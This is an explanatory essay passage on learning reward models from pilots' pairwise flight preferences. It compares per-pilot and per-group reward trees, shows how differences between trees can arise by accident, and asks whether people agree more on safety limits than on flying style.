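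Learning one reward for each group of pilots would work well if their standards vary by squadron or type of aircraft. It would also require fewer answers from each pilot than learning a separate reward for each one, because the program would learn from all the group's answers together. But the program would still assign a pilot with an unusual standard to the closest group, even if the fit was poor, and the researchers might never notice unless they checked the fit for each pilot.

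Bewley and colleagues suggest learning a separate reward tree for each expert. Engineers could compare the trees to find biases, inconsistencies and different trade-offs, and use them to evaluate and train the experts. For example, one pilot's tree might penalise any bank above 40 degrees, while another's allows it far from the target. The two pilots could look at that rule and discuss whether they really disagree. The study didn't test this idea, since a single formula supplied all the answers for each task.

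The main difficulty is that two trees can differ by accident. With 250 comparisons, the penalty on extra leaves lets the program keep a rule that corrects just two answers, so a couple of careless choices could add a rule to one pilot's tree. Different rules can also produce nearly the same scores when features rise and fall together. To check, researchers could divide one pilot's answers in half, learn a tree from each half, and see how well each tree predicts new answers. If these two trees differ as much as trees from different pilots do, the differences between pilots may be accidental.

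With separate trees, a student could see how two instructors' standards would score the same flight, and an engineer could train one agent in each style. Averaging the trees into one reward would be harder to justify, because the unit of each pilot's scores is arbitrary. Rescaling every pilot's scores to the same spread would give a pilot who barely cares about the differences between flights as much influence as one who cares a great deal.

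### Do pilots at least agree about safety?

A defender of a single reward could reply that these problems mostly concern style. Pilots may disagree about how gently to turn, but surely they all reject flying into the ground. Engineers could then build the same safety limits into every reward and let only style vary between pilots or groups.

If every pilot prefers one flight to another, the preferred flight also has the higher Borda count, so pooling their preferences preserves that ranking. Many limits don't depend on pilots' preferences, because a regulator or manufacturer has already set them. For example, an engineer can put a maximum speed into the reward whether or not every pilot likes it.

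The evidence that pilots agree more about safety than about style is thin. The jet study provides none, because its altitude floor came from the simulated judge's formula, not from pilots.

Pilots have also disagreed about risk, for example over the aircraft that rolled too abruptly and the captain who made a risky decision. In the chatbot comparisons, people's answers were, if anything, less consistent about harmlessness (*r*² = 0.77) than about helpfulness (*r*² = 0.89). Careless answers may partly explain the difference, and harmful text is very different from dangerous flying, but the result doesn't support the idea that people naturally agree more about safety.

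Pilots probably agree about flights that end in a crash, and disagree more about how much margin is enough. Almost everyone would accept that the chase needs an altitude floor, but they might differ over whether it should be at 50 or 80, and over whether a pilot who dips below it for a second to avoid a collision has flown badly. Researchers could test this by measuring agreement separately for pairs in which one flight breaks a written limit, pairs in which one comes close, and pairs in which both stay well clear. If agreement is high only in the first group, the shared safety rules would add little to the manuals, and someone would still have to decide how much risk the reward should treat as acceptable.
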